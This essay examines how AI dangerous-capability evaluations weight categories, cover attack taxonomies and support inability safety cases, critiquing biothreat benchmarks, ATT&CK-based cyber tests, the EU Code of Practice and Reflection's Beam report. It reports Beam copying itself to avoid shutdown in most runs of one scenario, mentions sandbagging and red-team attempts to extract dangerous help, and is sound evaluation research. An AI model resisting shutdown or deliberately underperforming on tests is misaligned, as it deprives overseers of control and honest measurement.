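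The team drafted a list of categories and asked ten biosecurity experts what was missing or wrong. This produced nine categories, divided into 27 elements. The same experts then named 117 tasks that would be necessary or useful to an attacker. Next, seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 queries, which are questions an attacker might ask while working on a task. The team cut these to 1,361 by merging duplicates and removing queries that were unclear, easy to answer without AI, or about terrorism in general.

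Several categories, such as target selection and operational security, have little to do with biology. Ackerman and colleagues included these two because they thought earlier benchmarks had neglected them. A test of laboratory knowledge alone would understate the danger of a model that mainly helps with planning.

Extra categories can also make an evaluation overstate danger. The first category includes the decision to pursue a biological weapon. The team included it because access to a capable model might make people more confident of success and so more willing to try. But someone who has already decided needs no help with the decision, so a high score in this category would make the model look more useful to that person than it is.

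The team also acknowledges gaps in the schema, which covers only bacteria and doesn't consider language models working with automated laboratories or with specialised AI tools for biological design. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) covers design tools, using eight risk categories drawn from sources that include US executive orders and the EU AI Act. Its designers kept only scenarios with matching laboratory data, so a dangerous scenario that nobody had measured could not become an item. The items therefore reflect which experiments scientists have done as well as the regulators' concerns behind the categories.

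*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) instead faults the bacterial framework for lacking an explicit scale of how far a request escalates towards serious misuse. Without one, an evaluator has no obvious way to decide how much more a dangerous answer should count than a mildly worrying one.

### What each category counts for

If every query earns one mark, acquisition makes up 20.5% of the score and attack enhancement 2.2%. If every category counts equally, each makes up 11.1%. An evaluator could also weight every element or every task equally, which leads to different results.

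| Category | Weight with equal elements | Weight with equal tasks | Weight with equal queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 11.1% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Target selection | 7.4% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Agent determination | 7.4% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Acquisition | 18.5% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Production | 14.8% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Weaponization | 11.1% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Delivery and execution | 14.8% | 12.8% | 12.6% |
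| Attack enhancement | 3.7% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Operational security | 11.1% | 11.1% | 7.0% |

A model that can answer everything except the queries on attack enhancement would score 97.8% if the evaluator pools the queries and 88.9% if the categories count equally. A model that fails only on acquisition would score 79.5% with pooled queries and also 88.9% with equally weighted categories.

The number of queries is a poor measure of a category's importance because it depends on how the team collected them. At least three people wrote queries for each task, or five if the experts thought AI might help with it extensively, and each person wrote roughly 5 to 15. Two equally important tasks could therefore have very different numbers of queries. Removing questions about terrorism in general probably also reduced the number of queries in the operational security category, which has 11.1% of the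 tasks but only 7.0% of the queries.

Pooling overstates the danger of a model whose strengths lie in large categories that attackers find easy anyway. It understates the danger of a model that is good at a small category where most attackers get stuck. Equal weighting makes small categories count as much as large ones, but it overstates the danger of a model that is good only at a minor category.

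The experts also recorded whether each task was essential to an attack or merely helpful. Weighting categories by that distinction would be better than weighting them by the number of queries, although some essential tasks may be easy for everyone.

### The same answers, different rankings

Ackerman and colleagues give an example of two models that answer 100 questions, split into ten groups of ten that cover different aspects of risk. The first model gets 40 right, four in each group. The second gets 50 right, with every question correct in five groups and none in the others. It does well on accuracy and novelty but gets nothing right in the groups about potential damage or uplift. The second model looks more dangerous by total score, but that could easily be wrong.

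Weighting the groups equally would not change the result, because they are all the same size. Under unequal weights, the first model still scores 40%, since it gets 40% in every group. The second model's score is the combined weight of its five good groups, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. It ranks above the first model only if those groups carry more than 40% of the total weight.

If the ten groups were necessary stages of an attack, the second model would be useless alone but excellent as an assistant to someone who could handle the other five, and no single set of weights can describe both situations.

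A reversal can also occur when the gap between two totals looks large. Suppose an evaluator regards five of the 14 tactics in the 2024 edition of ATT&CK as preparation and the other nine as later stages. Model A is good at preparation and poor at the later stages, while model B is moderately good at both.

| | Score on each of the five preparatory tactics | Score on each of the nine later tactics | Total with equal weights | Total with 80% on preparation and 20% on the rest |
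|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

When the tactics are weighted equally, preparation makes up 36% of the total and B scores higher. The models tie at 0.55 when preparation makes up half of the total, and A scores higher when it makes up more. A developer that adds safeguards to models scoring above 0.6 would add them to A under the second set of weights and to neither model under the first.

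In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, preparation was common, while lateral movement was rare but went with high risk scores. An evaluator could defend weighting tactics either by how often attackers want help with them, which would favour preparation, or by the seriousness of the attacks, which would favour later tactics such as lateral movement.

If attackers can easily prepare without help, weighting by frequency overstates A's danger, but weighting by seriousness understates it if the difficulty of preparing keeps most criminals from starting.

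If one model scores at least as high as another in every category, no choice of weights can put it behind. A weighted average must lie between a model's lowest and highest category scores, so A's total could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, and B's only from 0.5 to 0.6. An evaluator who published these ranges, along with the weight at which the ranking of two models reverses, would show readers how much the ranking depends on the blueprint.

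### How selection changed the weights

The queries were a starting point for the final test. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected more than 7,000 candidate items from three sources: people writing them through a web-based process, red teaming (in which people play the part of attackers), and existing benchmarks. The team removed duplicates, checked quality, and kept items that could reveal uplift, meaning help beyond what ordinary search tools provide. This left 1,010 items, about one in seven.

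Keeping only questions that are hard to answer by searching is sensible, because a model that repeats what anyone can find adds little danger. But the remaining questions are no longer a sample of everything an attacker needs to know. A category full of well-documented steps will lose questions, even if those steps are essential.

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried the test on an unnamed open model. Fifteen experts rated its responses on criteria including danger, accuracy and completeness. The team combined the ratings into a risk score and counted how many responses exceeded each of two thresholds. The figures below use the lower threshold. The team did not publish the number of responses in each category, but only certain counts are consistent with its percentages.

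| Category | Responses implied by the percentages | Share of all responses | Responses above the lower risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 173 | 14.1% | 8.7% |
| Target selection | 62 | 5.0% | 19.4% |
| Agent determination | 159 | 12.9% | 11.3% |
| Acquisition | 208 | 16.9% | 5.3% |
| Production | 318 | 25.9% | 9.1% |
| Weaponization | 119 | 9.7% | 12.6% |
| Delivery and execution | 142 | 11.6% | 15.5% |
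| Attack enhancement | 18 | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| Operational security | 29 | 2.4% | 3.4% |

(These numbers add up to 1,228. The team gives the number of responses for evaluation as 942, but its count of 124 above the threshold and its overall rate of 10.1% also fit 1,228.)

Operational security accounts for 11.1% of the tasks, 7.0% of the queries and 2.4% of the responses. The team unintentionally reduced the category's weight by deciding which questions were specific to biology, hard to search for and good enough to keep.

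In this pilot, however, the weights made almost no difference to the overall result. Of the pooled responses, 10.1% were above the threshold, and the equally weighted average of the nine categories was also 10.1%. Ackerman and colleagues gave every category an A on this measure, so any weighted average would also have earned an A. They concluded that the model's developer need not concentrate on particular categories when reducing its risk.

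That conclusion is much weaker for the smallest categories. The figures for attack enhancement and operational security each come from a single response above the threshold. If the responses were random samples, the 95% upper bounds would be about 24% for attack enhancement and 15% for operational security. The team gave an A to anything below 20%, so a larger sample could have lowered the grade for attack enhancement.

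The category that looks worst also depends on how the team combined the ratings. Target selection had the highest rate on the combined risk score. When the team counted only responses that exceeded the lower threshold on each of danger, accuracy and completeness, weaponization came first, with 16.0% of responses qualifying, and no operational security responses did. The choice of measure changes which category a developer tries to fix first, even when equal and pooled weights give the same total.

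### Splitting and merging categories

Dividing a category can change a model's score even if its answers stay the same. When MITRE split defense evasion into stealth and defense impairment in April 2026, the share of an equally weighted test devoted to those skills rose from 1/14 (7.1%) to 2/15 (13.3%). The score of a model that failed only those skills would fall from 92.9% to 86.7%, making it appear less dangerous. The split would make models that are good at evasion appear more dangerous.

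Fine divisions overstate danger when several items depend on the same piece of knowledge. Ackerman and colleagues warn that 10 or 20 questions may share one underlying factor. If 20 of a test's 100 questions depend on one fact, a model that learns it could gain 20 points, although an attacker would gain only one new piece of information.

Broad categories can hide a dangerous skill behind a low score that understates the risk. Suppose a category has ten items, and only one tests a skill that attackers badly need. A model that has mastered only that skill scores 10% in the category. Ackerman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model fails 75% of a set of questions, but its answers to the other 25% add up to fairly complete instructions for one task.

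### What revisions do to full coverage

An unchanged test can also lose coverage as its taxonomy grows. The Enterprise part of ATT&CK has grown steadily since version 15.1, the edition that 3CB uses.

| Version | Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Techniques and sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.1 | April 2024 | 14 | 202 | 435 | 637 |
| 16 | October 2024 | 14 | 203 | 453 | 656 |
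| 19 | April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 | 697 |
| 20 | October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 | 706 |

According to MITRE's *Version History*, version 15.1 was current only until 30 October 2024. 3CB, which used that version, came out the same month, so its taxonomy was out of date within weeks. The next version kept all 14 tactics and added a net total of one technique, so tactic-level coverage barely changed. But it also added 18 sub-techniques, so a test with an item for each of version 15.1's 637 entries would already have been incomplete.

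Such a test would cover at most 90% of the October 2026 list. The figure could be lower, because MITRE also withdraws and merges entries, and the totals show only the net change. But not every revision matters to evaluators. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reported that the biggest changes in that version were to defensive content. Evaluators have to read the release notes to find out whether a new edition affects their test, and a claim of full coverage means little unless the edition is stated.

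The missing 10% may matter more than its size suggests. In October 2026 MITRE added techniques that focus on AI or use it, along with a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A test frozen in 2024 would have no items written for these additions, which are probably among the most relevant to current models, so it would understate danger. It can also overstate danger if it still gives full credit for techniques that most defenders have since learned to block.

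### Records of human attackers

MITRE (2026) described its ATT&CK taxonomy as "grounded in real-world observations". This helps evaluators choose categories without filling a test with attacks that work only in theory. But almost all of those observations are of human attackers, who have limited time and patience.

A test based on past attacks understates the danger of a model whose advantage is that it doesn't work like a person. A method that would take a person thousands of hours of tedious work is unlikely to appear in incident reports, but a model might be able to carry it out cheaply overnight. The clearest known gap of this kind is the autonomous orchestration of a whole attack, for which Anthropic's researchers found no entry in ATT&CK.

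A coverage score can also overstate danger. ATT&CK includes many techniques that attackers already carry out easily with ordinary software. A model that mastered all of these would get a high score but might add almost nothing to what experienced criminals can already do.

The historical record for biological attacks is much thinner. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody on the project had ever planned such an attack, so they had to rely on past cases and deductive reasoning. They note that real attackers may be more motivated than benchmark writers to find unusual methods, so they think developers should combine benchmarks with red teaming.

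The team also asked its experts for tasks that would remain core requirements for at least five years. This keeps the schema usable for longer, but it favours steps that don't depend on new technology. Liu and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider both past bioterrorist attempts and capabilities that new technology might make possible. Future capabilities are harder to assess because experts have no records to check them against.

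### Uneven coverage in general benchmarks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities (behavioural tendencies) for developers to consider. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well existing benchmarks cover this list by having Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all 194,955 questions in six of them. Their analysis, which Caban cites, found no questions on three of the capabilities.

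The counts for the other categories were uneven. The model linked 104,640 questions to the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), but only 31 to offensive cyber capabilities and 17 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The analysis shows that a developer could not use high or low totals on these six benchmarks as evidence about cyberattacks. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, reasoning, common sense, social bias and truthfulness. None is a dedicated test of dangerous capabilities, so the figures do not show that developers fail to test for them.

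Weighting also changes the share of questions that test the tendency to use capabilities harmfully. They make up 0.95% of all the questions, but the figure rose to 12.35% when Prandi and colleagues gave each benchmark equal weight, regardless of its length. Almost all of them came from Humanity's Last Exam, which has only 2,500 questions, so they made up very little of the pooled total. Equal weighting can mislead too, because a reader could take 12.35% to mean that the benchmarks test this tendency fairly widely, when only one of the six tests it to any extent.

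The boundaries of a category can matter more than its weight. When the team grouped capabilities and propensities into broader risks, the number of questions relevant to cyber offence rose from 31 to 1,595. Of these, 1,353 were about lawlessness, the tendency to suggest or facilitate illegal activities. The team also counted these questions towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Reporting only the broader figure would greatly overstate how much the benchmarks test hacking.

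The smallest counts are also uncertain. To check Gemini's labels, experts labelled 597 questions drawn roughly in proportion to the size of each benchmark. Their chance-corrected agreement with Gemini on capabilities was 0.75. But if only 31 questions in the whole collection concern offensive cyber capabilities, such a sample would contain 0.1 of them on average. The check therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the true number is 31, 10 or 300.

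Other designers have handled uneven categories more openly. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), a set of 100 tasks on tracking disease outbreaks through genetic data, reports the number of tasks behind each category score. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, used a three-level list of topics to find and fill gaps. Counts and gap checks help readers notice when a percentage is based on two or three items, but they don't determine how much weight each category should have.

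### Teachers' ratings under different weights

The best evidence that weights can change real verdicts comes from schools. In *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Teacher Effect Estimates to Different Mathematics Achievement Measures* (2006), Lockwood, McCaffrey and colleagues studied "value-added" ratings, which try to separate how much a teacher improves pupils' test scores from what the pupils brought with them.

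Lockwood and colleagues followed one year group in a large American school district. Each pupil took a standard mathematics test in two parts, one with 30 questions on procedures such as computation and rounding, and the other with about 50 on problem solving. The researchers estimated each teacher's effect separately for each part, using 20 combinations of statistical model and adjustments for pupils' backgrounds.

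A teacher's rating on one part of the test only weakly predicted their rating on the other. The correlation never exceeded 0.46 for one year's teachers and 0.27 for the next year's. When the part of the test stayed the same and the statistical model or the adjustments changed, the correlations were usually above 0.8. The content of the test therefore affected the ratings more than technical choices that researchers had argued about for years.

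They then combined the parts using six sets of weights, ranging from problem solving alone to procedures alone in steps of 20 percentage points. For each set, they classified every teacher as above average, below average or not detectably different from average. Only 62% of the first year's teachers and 38% of the second year's kept the same classification under all six sets, and most of these teachers never differed detectably from the average. Among teachers who differed detectably under at least one set, only 26% in the first year and 16% in the second kept the same classification throughout.

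This complicates the argument that weights hardly matter when abilities rise together. Pupils' scores on the two parts had correlations of 0.59 to 0.76, so the two parts would have ranked the pupils fairly similarly. The ratings of their teachers still diverged, because they depended on differences in the pupils' progress and not on their general level. Developers also look at differences in progress when they compare a new model with its predecessor or try to measure the effect of a change in training. Their conclusions may therefore be more sensitive to weights than a ranking of weak and strong models would be.

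The study is small, covering 71 teachers in one district, and possibly unusual, because the two parts of the test correlated less strongly there than in the publisher's national sample. Two of the six sets of weights are also extreme, each ignoring half of the test. Lockwood and colleagues caution that the results might not hold elsewhere, and they recommend checking how sensitive ratings are to different ways of combining the items. This check would be even easier for a cyber test, since it needs only the existing category scores and a few lines of code.

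The hard part of such a check is choosing which sets of weights to include. Ackerman and colleagues point out that a small terrorist cell and a state weapons programme need different help. The danger from the cell comes mostly from a model that makes it possible to obtain and use any harmful agent at all, while the danger from the state may come from help with industrial-scale production or entirely new agents. An evaluator could set separate weights for each kind of attacker and report both totals.

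Averaging totals from different weightings could hide a serious danger. Suppose a model scores 0.8 with weights chosen for novices and 0.3 with weights chosen for a state programme, and the developer adds safeguards above 0.6. The average is 0.55, so the developer would not add safeguards, even though the model scored well above the threshold with the novice weights.

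## What a pass and a failure allow an evaluator to conclude

A total adds up passes and failures, which aren't equally good evidence, whatever weights an evaluator chooses. A pass shows that the model can do that item, unless it found a shortcut or had already seen the solution. A failure has more possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, or the evaluators may have given it poor instructions or tools, or picked one of the few items in the category that it can't do.

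Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some skill. A model with the skill would pass the test 60% of the time, and one without it would pass 2% of the time by finding a shortcut. A pass then raises the probability that the model has the skill to 97%, while a failure lowers it only to 29%. If better prompts and tools raise the 60% pass rate to 95%, a pass raises the probability to 98%, barely more than before, but a failure lowers it to 5%. Good elicitation therefore matters most to evaluators who want to draw conclusions from failures.

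According to the UK's AI Security Institute, research indicates that better elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computing power would.

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* counts a model as capable of a challenge if any attempt under any configuration succeeds. The team chose this rule because an attacker with a lot of computing power could probably find better elicitation than theirs. They describe the result as a "worst-case lower bound" on a model's offensive capabilities. A lower bound can show that a model is able to do something, but it can't show that a model is unable to, because better elicitation might raise it. A developer who released a model because of its low 3CB score would be wrongly assuming that the model can't do more than it did in testing.

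The rule also makes a failure more informative when the model has had more attempts. The team ran each pairing of model and challenge between 10 and 228 times, with a median of 20. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would have an 18% chance of passing with ten independent attempts and a 99% chance with 228.

### Choosing an item by its difficulty

One item per category is sometimes enough. Suppose a category has ten items, and any model that can solve one of them can also solve every easier one. Psychologists call such a set a Guttman scale. With perfect elicitation and no shortcuts, a single item would then support these conclusions:

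| Item used | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | It can solve at least 1 of the 10 | It can solve none |
| Fifth-easiest | It can solve at least 5 | It can solve at most 4 |
| Hardest | It can solve all 10 | It can solve at most 9 |

An evaluator who wants to show that a model is competent across a category should use the hardest item, and one who wants to show inability should use the easiest. A moderately difficult item supports neither claim. 3CB requires outside contributors to write challenges that a model about as capable as GPT-4 could solve, so passing one is now poor evidence of broad competence, while failing one would be more informative.

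This reasoning holds only if models find items difficult in the same order as the people who rated them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. The AI company Reflection published the report in November with Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection tested Beam and other open-weight models on 50 capture-the-flag challenges that Irregular had rated by difficulty.

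Most models solved all or nearly all of the 14 easy challenges, but none solved more than 6 of the 14 hard ones, and only one solved the single expert challenge. Beam solved just 9 of the easy challenges but the second-highest number of hard ones. An evaluator who gave Beam one easy challenge at random would have had a 36% chance of seeing it fail, and might then have concluded that it could not solve anything harder.

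This result comes from one model on one set of challenges, and some of the failures may reflect bad luck or poor elicitation. The challenges also cover several kinds of attack, so the order could still hold within each kind. But GPT-4o's results on 3CB were similarly uneven.

Evaluators can instead estimate difficulty from models' own results. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, demonstrated this with 22 models and three general benchmarks. Its method, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates each item's difficulty and separates the sources of variation in the scores. NIST found that the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. However, an item's estimated difficulty is an average over the models tested, and a new model can still depart from that average, as Beam did.

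### Categories an attack cannot do without

If an attack requires a certain step, a model that can't do that step can't complete the attack alone, however good it is at everything else. An evaluator who soundly shows that the model can't do the step therefore doesn't need to test the other categories to conclude that it can't complete the attack alone. Showing this still takes many test items in the category that covers the step, because a model that fails a few may still be able to do it.

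Few ATT&CK categories are essential to an intrusion, because intruders can often bypass them. For example, an intruder who starts with an administrator's password may not need privilege escalation.

Attackers can also hire help. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* cites a report that people with no expertise in cryptography were using AI to build ransomware and sell it as a service, so their customers don't need to write their own. Meta takes such markets into account in its risk thresholds. One scenario is the automated compromise of a well-protected company network, either quickly or for much less than black-market services would cost.

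A model's inability to perform a step therefore matters only to the extent that attackers would struggle to get help with that step elsewhere. If a criminal can buy that help for $2,000, the model's weakness adds $2,000 to the cost of an attack that might bring in millions. If nobody sells it, the weakness may prevent the attack. Testing the model can't show which case applies, because that depends on attackers and what they can buy. Physical laboratory work is probably a better candidate for an indispensable category than most cyber tactics, since skilled help with a biological weapon is presumably harder to buy.

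### The inability safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear energy already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the developer argues that an AI model does not cross any of several capability "red lines". In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give a much more detailed argument about a model's cyber offence capabilities. Their inability claim is that the model couldn't cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards, so refusals don't count in its favour.

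The developer begins with risk models, each combining a kind of attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone without technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, tests whose results should correlate with the real capability. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them.

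Next, the developer sets a threshold for each set, ideally by measuring how people at different skill levels perform without the AI model. The case succeeds if the model can't raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher. Finally, the developer runs the evaluation and argues that the results reflect the best the model can do.

This argument depends on coverage, though it doesn't need an item for every tactic. At most steps the developer has to defend a side-claim that nothing important is missing. The most important side-claim concerns the choice of risk models. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that an AI model that can't help with these probably can't help with harder ones. This extends the assumption about ordered difficulty from items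 to whole attacks, and a model with Beam's uneven results might violate it. Developers may also miss an easy risk model because governments sometimes keep attack methods secret.

The template relies on monitoring after release and on being able to take the model offline to deal with new kinds of attack, because nobody can list them in advance. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for open-source models, since people can keep copies.

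Another side-claim is that the proxy tasks adequately represent the risk. Developers under commercial pressure might choose tasks their model does badly on, and scoring tasks separately can miss what a model could do by combining skills. The template also lists two reasons why an evaluation might underestimate a model: the evaluators didn't try hard enough, or the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). It assumes, without evidence, that there are no other reasons.

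Goemans and colleagues describe uncertainty about completeness, including how many ways of testing a model are enough, as perhaps the core challenge for such cases. They treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. They also recommend setting thresholds conservatively, so that moderately underestimating the model's ability doesn't overturn the conclusion.

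### What rules and guidance ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is the most detailed official text on these questions. It is voluntary, as Georgetown University's research centre CSET explains, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

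Developers who sign the Code must ensure that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are accurate for the test setting. A developer might show this by using large enough samples or by repeating the test under different conditions. External validity means that the results are a reasonable guide to what the model would do outside that setting. Developers can support this by using varied test environments and documenting how they differ from the real world.

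A failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, so the Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation, at least matching what the relevant attackers could manage, and to minimise the risk of sandbagging. Their evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that might lower its scores. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported practices with the Code's elicitation requirements.

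The Code is much less specific about coverage. Its final text lists 14 model capabilities and ten propensities, one more of each than in the analysis by Prandi and colleagues. Developers must consider these as possible sources of risk, but the appendix on evaluations doesn't require an item for each or set a minimum number per category.

Under the Code, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than a safe reference model on every relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. There must also be no new risk scenario and no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model then doesn't need an independent external evaluation. Comparing the models on each benchmark is more cautious than comparing their total scores, because a low score on one benchmark can't offset a high score on another. But if a benchmark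 has only one item per category, two models with the same score may have passed different items, so the score could still hide a dangerous difference.

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance in January 2026 on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but thinks they may be particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money. In July, an international network, NAAIMES (2026), published a best-practice document for automated evaluations whose scope excludes interpreting the results.

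### How Reflection assessed Beam

Reflection rated Beam's effect on four systemic risks as "Limited". This means that Beam does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially expand the threats people face, compared with similar open-weight models. The rating is therefore about what Beam adds to existing risks, and is not an inability claim. These were the main tests behind it:

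| Risk | Test | Items | Beam's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Four sets of knowledge questions | 200, 96, 107 and 100 | 48.5%, 37.9%, 52% and 61% |
| | Designing DNA fragments | 10 sequences | Passed 82.1% of completed attempts |
| | Evading DNA suppliers' checks | 10 sequences | Average score of 27.9% |
| | Trial with novices | 20 people, one virus | Mean score of 0.4, against 6.6 with Kimi K3 |
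| Chemical weapons | Multiple-choice questions | 408, across eight topics | 62.4% |
| Loss of control | Simulated chances to escape or weaken control | 16 scenarios, across four behaviours | Violation rates of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 |
| Cyber offence | Capture-the-flag challenges | 50, across five areas | 9 of 14 easy, about half of 21 medium, second-most hard, no expert |

(Reflection also tested how often Beam refuses dangerous requests, how easily a monitor can follow its reasoning, and how often it mentions that it is being tested. Outside companies ran further tests.)

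The four risks don't quite match the Code's list, which groups biological and chemical weapons with radiological and nuclear ones and adds harmful manipulation. Reflection has some refusal tests for nuclear weapons and persuasion, but doesn't rate either one separately.

The comparison with other models is fairly convincing for biological knowledge. Beam beat the human reference score on all four sets of questions, so a claim that it lacks this knowledge would have failed. But Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, scored higher than Beam or within two percentage points of it on every set. The evidence on practical ability is much more limited, covering two computer-based steps with ten sequences for each and no laboratory work. Reflection also cites real-world barriers to misuse as a reason for the rating. This assumes that some of the steps missing from the evaluation are indispensable,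 but Reflection did not test whether people could get past them.

In the trial, ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3 to write a laboratory plan. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Even if Beam helped one novice in ten that much, a group of ten would include no such novice 35% of the time. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was too small for statistical significance, but concludes that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is too strong, especially because the trial had no group working without AI.

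For chemical weapons, Reflection concludes that Beam's knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". Reflection's only capability test for this risk left out information too sensitive to publish, so the test can't show that Beam's knowledge goes no further. Beam scored near the low end of the range for the models tested, which better supports the narrower claim that Beam adds little.

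The loss-of-control results, which measure what Beam tends to do when it has the opportunity, show how much can depend on the choice of item. "Unauthorized persistence" (for instance, copying itself elsewhere to avoid a shutdown) had three scenarios with 20 runs each, and all the violations came from one scenario. If about the same number of runs counted in each, the overall rate of 0.3 means that Beam broke the rules in roughly nine out of ten runs of that scenario. An evaluator who had used only one of the three scenarios would have had a two-in-three chance of missing the problem. Some other models scored zero on the scenario where Beam broke the rules only because they didn't notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

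Reflection describes Beam as reliable at routine cyberattacks but unable to carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish. Beam solved 9 of 14 easy challenges, which isn't very reliable, but outside testing by Irregular supports the second claim. In those tests, Beam's average success rates were 43–60% on separate tasks, and it completed none of the end-to-end scenarios. Irregular concluded that the version it tested did not materially change the threat.

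Reflection calls strong results on such challenges "necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world offensive uplift". The claim that they are necessary is doubtful, because Beam worked alone in every challenge, and a model that fails alone may still help a skilled person. Reflection also acknowledges that the challenges did not test persistence, finding new vulnerabilities at scale, or attacks on hardened real targets.

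Elicitation is probably the weakest part of the evaluation. Reflection ran Beam in its own agent software, which it had not tuned for cybersecurity, and admits that better software could raise the scores significantly. It argues that the gap between Beam and an autonomous attacker is too large for this to matter. But anyone can download Beam and train it further, and Reflection recommends it as a base for fine-tuning. The report describes no test of a version fine-tuned for attacks, so it would be hard to show that the elicitation matched what a capable attacker could do, as the Code requires.

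The security company Gray Swan also tried to get dangerous help from Beam, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. It succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, but in most of the cyber ones. The description of these tests overstates their coverage. Gray Swan used 50 biological and 50 chemical scenarios, but the tasks listed by subject area total 150 for each. The 100 cyber scenarios supposedly span 163 ATT&CK techniques, although each scenario targets only one. The larger figures probably describe the pool from which Gray Swan chose its scenarios.

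Reflection's other reasons for the cyber rating include the benefits of open release to defenders, which it doesn't measure, and "limited marginal uplift over tools already available", which nearly assumes the conclusion. The baseline for its comparison with existing models also changes with every release. If each of ten successive models made attackers 5% more effective than the one before, each increase might seem immaterial, but together they would make attackers 63% more effective. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a reference model to have been on the market before the Code's publication or to have passed its own full risk assessment.
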